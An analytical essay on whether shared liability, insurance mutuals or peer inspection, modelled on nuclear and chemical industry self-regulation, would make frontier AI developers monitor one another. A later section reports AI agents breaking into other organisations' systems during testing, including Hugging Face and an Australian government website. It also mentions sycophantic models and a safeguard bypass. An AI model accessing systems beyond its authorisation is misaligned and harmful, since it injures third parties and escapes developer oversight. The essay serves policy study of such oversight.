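| If careless firms report one in five | 0.1 | 0.2 | 30 |
| If careless firms report one in ten | 0.1 | 0.1 | No number is enough |

A careless firm that reported only one event in twenty would look twice as safe as the careful firm. Penalising firms for each event they report encourages under-reporting, because it punishes honest firms most.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, runs a programme that studies near misses. Its staff search plants' own event reports and inspectors' findings, then calculate how likely each event was to lead to serious damage to the reactor core. An event counts as a "precursor" if that probability was at least one in a million. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026) reports 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest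 total for any ten-year period since the programme began. That is about one per reactor every 13 years, so even these near misses are too rare to give quick information about a single plant.

The precursors are still useful for deciding which equipment and practices to check. Emergency diesel generators accounted for 16 of them in the latest three years, equalling the programme's record. Where inspectors found a failing that made an event much more dangerous, the usual causes were inadequate procedures and poor systems for correcting known faults.

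### What inspectors can check instead

Inspectors can also check care directly, by reading a plant's procedures, counting its qualified staff and watching its emergency drills. But a plant can prepare for each of these checks without becoming much safer, by writing procedures that nobody follows, filling vacancies only on paper, or rehearsing only the drill that inspectors will watch.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, reviewed near misses at American nuclear plants in 2010. During an emergency at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, the owner failed to staff its emergency teams within the required time. Checking a list of qualified employees beforehand might not have revealed this problem. At Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, the owner stopped routinely replacing safety components before it had a new programme to monitor their wear. An electrical device past its service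 life then failed and disabled critical safety equipment. An inspector could have found that device by comparing its age with its rated life. But the group argues that many of the year's events happened because owners, and often the NRC, tolerated problems they already knew about.

Holmström and Milgrom analysed the wider difficulty in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), using a model in which a worker divides her effort among tasks, some easier to measure than others. If the tasks compete for her time, rewarding the easily measured ones draws effort from the rest. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker that reward should be, and sometimes a fixed salary is best.

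Suppose a safety manager works 40 hours a week. Each hour she spends updating procedures reduces expected losses by 1, and each hour looking for worn equipment reduces them by 3. On a fixed salary, she splits her time equally and reduces expected losses by 80. If an insurer pays her for every updated procedure, she may spend the whole week on procedures and reduce expected losses by only 40, although an inspector reading the files will see twice as many updates.

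The fixed salary works only if she cares about the job without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks to different people, so that rewarding one person for paperwork does not take anyone away from the equipment.

### What reactor owners owe for one another's accidents

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any of their plants. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance against claims from the public. If an accident costs more than that, every owner pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This payment is called a retrospective premium because it is due only after an accident.

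With 95 reactors in the pool, retrospective premiums could raise about $15 billion, provided every owner could pay. If claims seemed likely to exceed this, owners could owe up to 5 per cent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor. Congress would then have to decide whether to provide further relief.

An accident that caused $2 billion of damage would cost owners about $16 million per reactor. The owner of the damaged reactor would pay the same premium as the rest, although it would also lose its plant. The premiums therefore give owners a reason to monitor one another but add little to an owner's reason to run its own plant carefully.

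The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. In a blog post, Reddy argues that it did so partly because operators realised that others' negligence could cost them retrospective premiums. But the accident cost insurers about $71 million in claims and litigation, less than the $140 million that the first layer of insurance then provided, so other owners did not have to contribute. They could not have been sure of this in 1979, and may have feared a worse accident, but the threat of retrospective premiums is unlikely to have been their main reason for founding INPO.

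INPO's budget is about $110 million a year, or nearly $1.2 million per reactor. To save owners that much in retrospective premiums alone, INPO would have to prevent, about once every 140 years, an accident large enough to exhaust the pool. It might do so, but nobody could confirm that from the accident record, and the owners have other reasons to pay for INPO.

### Inspectors from other plants

All the companies that operate or are building American commercial reactors belong to INPO, which had 22 members in 2025. A team of INPO employees and "peers", people who do similar jobs at other plants, visits each plant about every two years. INPO expected to borrow about 650 peers for short assignments in 2025. Other employees of member companies work at INPO for 18 to 24 months.

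The teams compare a plant with standards that members help write and that often go beyond federal rules. They brief the company's chief executive and give the plant a written report and a numerical rating that affects its insurance rates. Between visits, INPO staff study each plant's operating data for early signs of decline.

This arrangement avoids much of the free-riding described earlier, because members pay compulsory dues and INPO decides when to visit. A visiting maintenance manager can recognise a shortcut that an outsider would miss, and can take good ideas back to his own plant. He might also be lenient with colleagues who could later inspect that plant, though INPO's permanent staff have less reason to be.

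INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that plant employees will speak frankly. Confidentiality also reduces the harm an honest plant suffers from reporting near misses, but it prevents the public from checking whether the evaluation teams are lenient.

If a member does not respond to criticism, INPO's chief executive can approach the member's chief executive and then its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO said in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) that it had never needed to do this, but that suspension would make it harder for a company to get insurance. If a company fails to report a breach of federal rules to the NRC, INPO must make sure that the NRC learns of it.

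### Did peer inspection make reactors safer?

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is a detailed study of INPO. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Rees found that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He thought it helped that there were few companies and that regulation limited competition between them. He also called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one case the NRC did its own inspection and ordered a shutdown.

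Operating data fit his account. INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year and produced 63 per cent of its maximum output. By 2007 most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and the median plant produced over 91 per cent. Workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

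These figures do not show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every operator joined, so there are no American non-members to compare with. Owners had a reason to improve even without INPO, because a plant that runs without interruption sells more electricity. The NRC also strengthened its requirements after Three Mile Island, and it now keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating site.

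Shared reputation may have mattered more to owners than shared liability. INPO says the industry's support comes from recognizing that one company's actions affect all the others. If an accident elsewhere led the government to close a 1,000-megawatt reactor for six months, the owner would lose about $163 million in sales, assuming the reactor normally ran at 93 per cent of capacity and sold power at $40 per megawatt-hour. That is slightly more than the largest ordinary retrospective premium. The accident could have this effect without injuring anyone outside the plant, as long as it frightened the public. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the AI industry's collective reputation in the same way.

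Fear for the industry's reputation does not by itself prevent free-riding, but the NRC makes free-riding riskier because it can close an individual plant. That threat could become stronger or weaker. In 2026, after a new law and an executive order called for reform, NRC staff recommended revising the basic inspections that every plant receives.

The NRC's public ratings also do little to distinguish one plant from another. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category. Nearly all of them may be well run, but a peer would need more detailed information to tell which of the 90 was getting careless.

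### The chemical industry's code

American chemical companies also feared for their shared reputation, but their association had much less power over them than INPO had over reactor owners. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another.

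In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but King and Lenox point out that it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, nobody else had to verify it, and by the time of the study the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

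King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They measured emissions of toxic chemicals because accidents were too rare to be a good measure of a company's performance. They adjusted for the size of each facility, what it made and how poisonous each chemical was. Members started out dirtier than similar companies and did not improve faster, and in some analyses they improved more slowly.

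That slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. This test was weak because most members had belonged from the start and few companies joined or left. Members might also have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully, a problem that also affects near-miss reports. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so members did improve, but there is no sign that the programme made them improve faster than others.

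Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion. Using data from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that Responsible Care raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants.

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), the same researchers' main estimate is that the programme reduced accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69 per cent. To allow for differences between companies that joined and those that did not, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made companies more likely to join. The estimate is reliable only if that pressure did not affect accidents in other ways. When they instead matched members' plants with similar ones, the reduction was only 0.66. *Does industry self-regulation reduce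 industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on the research, defines these accidents as ones that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

Members may have worked harder on accidents than on pollution because an explosion does more damage to the industry's reputation than a steady leak. The main estimate implies about 4.3 accidents a year per 100 plants without the programme and 1.3 with it. Researchers with data on nearly 3,000 plants can detect that difference, but a neighbour judging one plant by its accidents would need about 100 accident-free years before the evidence favoured the lower rate by 20 to 1.

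Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry set up Responsible Care. That protection left each member with less to lose from another's carelessness, and so with less reason to monitor the others.

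In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later argued that effective programmes rely on pressure from governments or campaign groups, and that the more successful ones often use outsiders to check compliance. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. The effect may have been too small to detect. But if the certifiers mainly checked that companies had the right procedures, companies could have passed by improving their paperwork.

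## Proposals for shared liability among frontier AI developers

American reactor owners must help pay if another owner's plant causes a very large accident. Several writers have proposed something similar for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems. The proposals differ in how much each company would owe and in whether its rivals or an insurer's staff would monitor it.

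### Friedman's plan

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, relies most directly on rivals to monitor one another. Under his plan, a developer that causes a catastrophe would pay damages up to a threshold, normally the point at which its assets run out. The other developers would pay the rest, in proportion to how risky each one is. A formula would estimate that risk from factors such as each developer's computing power, model size and revenue from AI products.

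Friedman was a law student who had spent the summer of 2025 as a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI. He modelled the plan on state guaranty funds for insurers, though insurers' investments became riskier after states set those funds up.

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman argues that developers spend too little on safety, partly because they are judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay full damages for the largest harms they might cause. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion of damage and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and he argues that AI could help cause something worse. Developers are also racing one another, which he describes as a prisoner's dilemma in which each cuts corners because it can't trust the others not to, even if all would prefer to put safety first. He adds that regulators know less than the developers and move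 more slowly.

The plan leaves developers to decide how to reduce the risk they share. They might agree to outside audits, or form a mutual insurer as many large American law firms have done. They might also share alignment tools, which help keep an AI system behaving as its developer intends. At present, a developer pays to build such a tool, and its rivals can copy it. If the developer also had to pay for its rivals' catastrophes, it would want them to use the tool.

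### A catastrophe that costs $500 billion

Suppose developer A causes $500 billion of damage and can pay only $100 billion. Its four peers, which are equally risky under the formula, owe $100 billion each. If A is careless, the chance of this catastrophe rises by 0.1 percentage point a year.

| | No shared liability | Peers can pay in full | Peers can pay only $20 billion each |
|---|---|---|---|
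| A pays | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Each peer pays | $0 | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Victims' unpaid loss | $400 billion | $0 | $320 billion |
| Average yearly cost of A's carelessness to each peer | $0 | $100 million | $20 million |

Suppose a team of experts could monitor A for $30 million a year and would correct its carelessness half the time. If the peers can pay in full, the team saves each of them $50 million a year, so any one of them would gain by hiring it alone, though each would prefer that another peer hire it. If they can pay only $20 billion, the team saves each of them $10 million a year, so none would hire it alone, but all four would gain by splitting the cost.

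In the second case the peers are judgment-proof too, so an even larger catastrophe would give them no more reason to monitor A.

### Does fear of reckless rivals sharpen monitoring?

The plan could create moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is the threshold at which peers start to pay. If A must use up its own assets first, it loses $100 billion with or without the plan, so it has the same reason to be careful.

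Friedman is not sure that bankrupting a developer is always wise. It might be close to an important safety discovery, or less scrupulous companies might hire its staff and buy its assets. He therefore considers lower thresholds for shared liability, such as a fixed sum or a percentage of what the developer could pay. A developer might then take more risk, but Friedman argues that its peers, fearing this, would have more reason to restrain it. He calls this moral hazard "a sort of feature, not a bug."

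A lower threshold would give the peers more reason to monitor, but it may not make anyone safer. Suppose care would cost A $80 million a year and prevent the rise in risk. With a threshold of $100 billion, care saves A $100 million a year, so A takes care without being monitored. If the threshold falls to $50 billion, care saves A only $50 million, and A stops. Each peer now owes $112.5 billion after a catastrophe, so the monitoring team is worth about $56 million a year to each of them. They hire it for $30 million, and A is careful half the time, whereas before the change A was careful all the time and nobody had to pay for a team.

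The argument works better for carelessness that already exists. If care cost A $200 million a year, A would refuse it today, although it would prevent $500 million of damage on average. Under Friedman's plan, the peers would bear $400 million of that damage. They could pay A just over $100 million a year, enough to make care worthwhile for A, and still save just under $300 million. Friedman points out that the cost of this carelessness now falls on victims, who are much less able than rival developers to do anything about it.

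He suggests other ways to limit moral hazard if the threshold is low. The peers' payments could be loans that A must repay, which would help only if A survived and kept earning money. The government could also deny grants to a developer that had triggered the plan.

Friedman also expects that, under the formula, a safer developer would owe less when a peer fails. But computing power and revenue mostly measure a developer's size. If the formula counted only computing power and peer B halved its own, B's share of A's unpaid $400 billion would fall from $100 billion to about $57 billion. If B instead stayed the same size and halved the chance that its models would cause a catastrophe, it would still owe $100 billion.

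### A court must first hold someone liable

Friedman acknowledges that his plan needs effective liability law, because the peers owe nothing unless A is liable. If victims could win only one case in five, A's carelessness would cost each peer $20 million a year instead of $100 million, even if every peer could pay in full.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence about a model's design and training is inside the developer's laboratory. It has published a model bill that would impose strict liability. Another model bill drafted for the group, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products and allow joint and several liability "across the AI value chain." That would link a developer with the businesses that supply or use its model, rather than with rival developers.

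*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes reducing developers' liability rather than sharing it. Developers could choose to be certified by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees, and in return would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. If a customer used a certified developer's model to attack a power grid, there might be no liability for other developers to share.

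The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan raises the more basic objection that tort liability is inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects perverse. He argues that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs. He is criticizing tort law in general, but his criticism applies to Friedman's plan, which builds on tort law.

### A specialised insurer

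In a 2025 article on regulation by insurance, Trout proposes a scheme that relies less on rivals. It would require the few frontier developers to insure against specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, for about $2 billion or more each. The policies could not exclude these risks, and the insurer would need a high rating for financial strength. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, which he says did not fund the article.

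Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Otherwise, the largest technology companies would insure themselves, and no outsider would have a new reason to check their work. He also argues against a broad requirement with coverage limits of about $100 million, because insurers would probably compete for that business with little investigation and wait to see what claims came in.

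Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects few to offer a developer more than $500 million of such cover. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers provide the cover through a joint underwriting association if the developers did not. He prefers a mutual because it would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers, much as INPO borrows staff from nuclear plants.

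Members of such a mutual would have far less at stake than under Friedman's plan. If five equal members shared a $2 billion payment, each would lose $400 million instead of $100 billion. A catastrophe that exhausts $2 billion of cover is presumably more likely than one that costs $500 billion, so A's carelessness might raise its annual chance by a full percentage point. That would cost the mutual an average of $20 million a year, or $4 million per member, which is too little for a member to hire the $30 million team. If the mutual's own inspectors corrected the carelessness half the time, it could justify spending up to $10 million a year on them.

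Trout thinks that, beyond a certain level of damage, raising the possible bill does little to make insurers or developers work harder on safety. If he is right, the difference between $2 billion and $100 billion matters less than it appears to. He reports that insurers give much more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million, which lends his view some support. But we can't infer from this how a developer would respond to a bill that could ruin it.

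The legal scholars Schwarcz and Wolff, whose work Trout discusses, doubt that insurers could price each developer's risk accurately, since insurers have struggled with cyber insurance. Trout concedes that the problem is serious but replies that an insurer can refuse cover until a developer adopts a particular safeguard. Even a crude premium that rises with the scale of a developer's operations could discourage the developer from expanding too fast, though it might not make the developer more careful.

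He also identifies a danger in having only one insurer. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to compare a company's conduct with ordinary practice in its industry. An insurer that covers every developer could therefore save money by keeping ordinary practice undemanding, an incentive that strict liability would remove.

### Other ways to pool the losses

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) combine several of these ideas in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. A mutual would let developers insure one another, fund safety research together and put pressure on careless members. Residual liability could make the industry share what a bankrupt developer still owed, and the government would cover losses too large for private companies. They expect private insurance to handle catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with strain.

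A government backstop would also limit what rivals stand to lose. In the example, if the government paid everything above $200 billion, each of A's peers would owe $25 billion instead of $100 billion, and A's carelessness would cost each of them $25 million a year. The government could partly make up for their weaker incentive to monitor A by attaching safety requirements to the backstop.

Four of the report's authors, including Trout, work for AIUC. Others work for insurers, brokers, and OpenAI and Anthropic, two developers that might join such a mutual. The report notes that not all its authors endorse every claim. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026), also from AIUC, argues that a mutual would enforce standards, organise peer review of incidents and pool safety research. A legal requirement to insure would enlarge AIUC's market.

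Trout (2025) supports the case for mutuals by noting that they account for nearly all the best-known examples of insurers acting as effective regulators. But a list of successes doesn't show how often mutuals succeed. The mutual insurer owned by Ohio's savings institutions, for example, collapsed in 1985.

Afroze designed her pools for a different group of companies, those that sell or use AI in finance, health care and employment. The pools would run like the shipowners' clubs they are modelled on. Organisations above a certain size would have to join, for example those that use AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. The pool would pay victims without making them prove fault, then recover the money from any member that had been negligent. Each pool might cover claims of up to $50 million itself, share those up to $500 million with the other pools, and buy reinsurance above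 that. These amounts are better suited to claims over a faulty hiring system than to a $500 billion catastrophe.

Trout (2024) proposed that the government indemnify AI developers and charge each a fee based on its risk. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, and would reward honest answers using a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Competing developers would contribute what they know without having to pay for one another's failures.

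Investors could also bear some of the loss. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers receive regular payments from a developer but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. Trout and Koyejo's group see a use for these bonds but point out that investors know much less about the risks than developers do, so someone would still have to assess those risks.

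| Proposal | Who pays for a developer's catastrophe | Who would monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Residual liability | The developer, then its rivals | Rivals, or auditors they hire |
| Developers' mutual | All members, up to the policy limit | The mutual's staff, with help from members' engineers |
| Joint underwriting association | Insurance companies, up to the policy limit | The association's staff |
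| Pools modelled on shipping | Businesses in the same sector | Professional managers, under a board of members |
| Government indemnity | The government, which charges developers fees | Experts who answer surveys, including developers |

### Insurance and legislation in 2026

In 2026, developers could buy far less insurance than these plans called for. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offered up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, a fortieth of Trout's minimum. The head of Testudo, a company that insures AI risks, said the largest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sold it.

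Anthropic gave investors a similar warning as it prepared to go public. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's statement that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Much smaller losses can also exceed a developer's cover. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not pay all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

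Insurers are cautious partly because many of their customers depend on the same few models. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It concluded that the clearest new difficulty was a fault in one model that causes losses for many policyholders at once.

Legislators were meanwhile considering certification. Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut passed a law creating a pilot scheme under which the state may approve up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help a company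 defend itself in court. These measures delegate monitoring to private organisations without making developers liable for one another.

The essay objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own auditors, who might go easy on them to keep the work. It proposes requiring liability insurance instead. The version published in AI Frontiers argues that an insurer has reason to keep checking because its own money stays at risk for as long as the policy runs. A developers' mutual would only partly meet the objection, because its money would be at risk but the companies it inspected would own it.

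Friedman's plan could face a different conflict of interest, because rivals may gain from restraining one another even when safety does not require it. If delaying A's new model by a year would earn B $300 million in extra sales, B would have reason to call the model dangerous whether or not it was. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, made a related complaint in September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a joint standards body. He accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

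Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements between developers would probably be legal under antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that lawyers warned that coordination among the large laboratories could count as an illegal restriction of output. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government to consider an exemption for safety work, while OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, thought it unnecessary. An exemption would make it easier for developers to restrain a reckless rival, but they could also use it to exclude competitors that take proper care.

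## Whether frontier AI developers could monitor one another

No law yet makes a frontier developer pay for a rival's catastrophe. For now, developers' main reason to care about one another's conduct is that one company's failure can damage the others' reputation or bring new rules on all of them. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* calls the largest AI firms hostages of one another, and notes that American public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. In November 2026 the Australian government published recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. On the same day, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), it announced plans for mandatory safety rules covering every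 frontier AI company operating in the country.

Shared liability would add a direct financial cost. Whether that would make developers monitor one another depends on how many there are, what they can see, how they can punish one another and what they would gain by staying quiet.

### Five developers or ten

Six American companies signed the White House accord on AI safety in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia mainly sells the chips that others use to train their models, so a reasonable count of American developers near the frontier is five. The boundary is blurred, since Microsoft and Amazon also train models. Mistral in France and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu in China bring the total to ten, though the models from these five generally trail the best American ones.

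In the earlier example of a $500 billion catastrophe, a monitoring team cost $30 million a year and saved A's peers $200 million in total. With five developers, each of A's four peers saves $50 million, so any one of them would gain by hiring the team alone. With ten, each peer saves about $22 million, so none would gain by hiring it alone. Even with four peers, if each decides alone, like the peers in the earlier group of four, then about half the time nobody hires a team. But four companies should find it fairly easy to agree to share one.

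Foreign developers are a more serious problem than free-riding. An American law could hardly make a Chinese company pay for OpenAI's failures or let Anthropic's engineers into its offices. A pool limited to the five American developers would leave the other five unmonitored.

Most of the foreign developers also publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) of at least some of their models. Anyone can download these models, alter them and run them. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that a developer cannot recall weights once they are out of its control. Peers would therefore have to find a fault before release, because afterward they might have thousands of users to worry about instead of one company.

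Voluntary agreements so far have not included some of the largest companies. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Canada's Cohere, signed the Paris call, a declaration on AI safety, but Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

### What a rival can test from outside

Any developer can pay to use a rival's released model and test how it behaves. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own tests on each other's public models, with some of the surrounding safeguards relaxed so that they would not interfere with the tests. Both published their results that August.

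Anthropic tested four OpenAI models in simulated situations. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well overall as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with harmful requests. Every model tested from either company except o3 was sometimes sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted. But in tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

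The exercise is good evidence that rivals have the skill to find one another's faults and will sometimes publish them. But it covered only publicly available models, and neither company was liable for the other's mistakes. Each company also had to consent to being tested. A few weeks before the results appeared, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service but had promised to keep access open for safety evaluations.

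These tests did not show either company how the other trained its models, how its staff used unreleased ones, or how well it protected them from theft. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without outside regulators seeing it. Competitors would see even less of this internal use than regulators would.

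By late 2026, unreleased models may have been the most important ones to examine. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think it would now be unsafe to release their companies' strongest models. A rival that could test only released models would miss the ones that most worried these employees.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

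Several AI systems got into other organisations' computers in 2026. As Biometric Update notes, the best-known cases all happened during testing, before the systems reached customers, so rivals could not have found them by checking released products.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
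| An OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government website | June | OpenAI told Australia in September |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July |

The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's technical report, and those for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency. The victim or the developer reported each incident, and no rival did. OpenAI had the records of its agents' work but did not connect them to the breach until four days after Hugging Face had made it public. A competitor without those records would have had little chance of doing better.

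Outside researchers found the incident difficult to reconstruct even with OpenAI's help. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

There may have been many smaller warning signs. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The number is an allegation, but if it is even roughly right, warning events are much more common at AI developers than at nuclear plants. Suppose a careless developer has 40 a year and a careful one has 4. A month without an event would be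 about 20 times as likely at the careful developer as at the careless one.

But that calculation assumes the careless developer reports all its events. The Australian government called the disclosure of the June incident inadequate, and its review recommended considering whether to require companies to report such incidents within a fixed time. Frontier developers seem to have plenty of near misses, so the main obstacle to learning from them, unlike for reactor owners, may be that companies keep them private.

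### What exclusion would cost

Suppose a developer gains $1 billion by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, and its peers notice such releases half the time. A penalty must cost the developer more than $2 billion to deter it.

Expulsion from an industry body would probably be a far smaller loss than that. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies hope to launch such a body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. It would be modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can put a broker out of business because federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to it.

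The three AI companies wanted the federal government to oversee their standards body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Nothing announced so far would stop a developer expelled from the new authority from training and selling models. Meta may not join. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea.

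Expulsion from a liability pool like Friedman's might even reward a developer, because it would no longer have to pay for its rivals' catastrophes. A nineteenth-century bank, by contrast, lost access to emergency loans when it left its clearinghouse. The pool would need to fine careless members or charge them a larger share of the costs, and the law would have to stop them from leaving.

Insurers still offer little cover for AI catastrophes, so being refused cover would be a serious penalty for a developer only if the law required insurance to train or sell a frontier model.

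Withdrawing cloud services is a much stronger threat. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from other companies, and losing it suddenly could halt training and sales. But Anthropic's main suppliers include Amazon and Google, which also own shares in it. If either cut Anthropic off, it would lose a large customer and damage its own investment. Google, Meta and xAI have large data centres of their own, so the threat would have little force against them. The other members may also find a large developer too important to exclude, as with the Metropolitan National Bank in 1884.

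A government can impose a severe penalty more easily. In June 2026, a US directive required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, after concerns about a way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

### Rivals who gain from an accusation

A developer that gets a competitor's model withdrawn may win that competitor's customers, whereas a villager who shuns a careless neighbour loses that neighbour's help at harvest. The prospect of winning customers makes a developer's threat of punishment more believable, but it also invites false accusations, which could cause problems for Friedman's plan.

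Suppose a developer gains $1 billion by skipping tests, and an accusation leads to a $3 billion penalty. If rivals accuse a careless developer half the time and never accuse a careful one, carelessness costs $1.5 billion on average, so the developer is better off running the tests. If they instead accuse a careless developer 60 per cent of the time and a careful one 50 per cent of the time, accusations are more frequent, but carelessness adds only $300 million to the expected penalty, so the developer skips the tests. More punishment therefore doesn't deter carelessness more unless someone can check whether an accusation is true.

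Inspection is another way to gain at a competitor's expense. INPO can borrow a maintenance manager from one nuclear plant to examine another because the two owners compete very little over how they run reactors. An OpenAI engineer who spent a week studying how Anthropic trains its models would learn things very useful to OpenAI, and even an honest engineer could not forget them after returning.

### Who could pay

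Google's parent company, Alphabet, made an audited profit of about $100 billion in 2024, and Meta made about $62 billion. The latest press figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are unaudited and show revenue rather than profit. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in September 2026. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both companies spend heavily on computing.

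If each peer owed $100 billion after a catastrophe, Alphabet might be able to borrow the money and repay it over several years. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have to raise it from investors, just when investors had the most reason to doubt the industry. Those two companies might be judgment-proof for much of what they owed.

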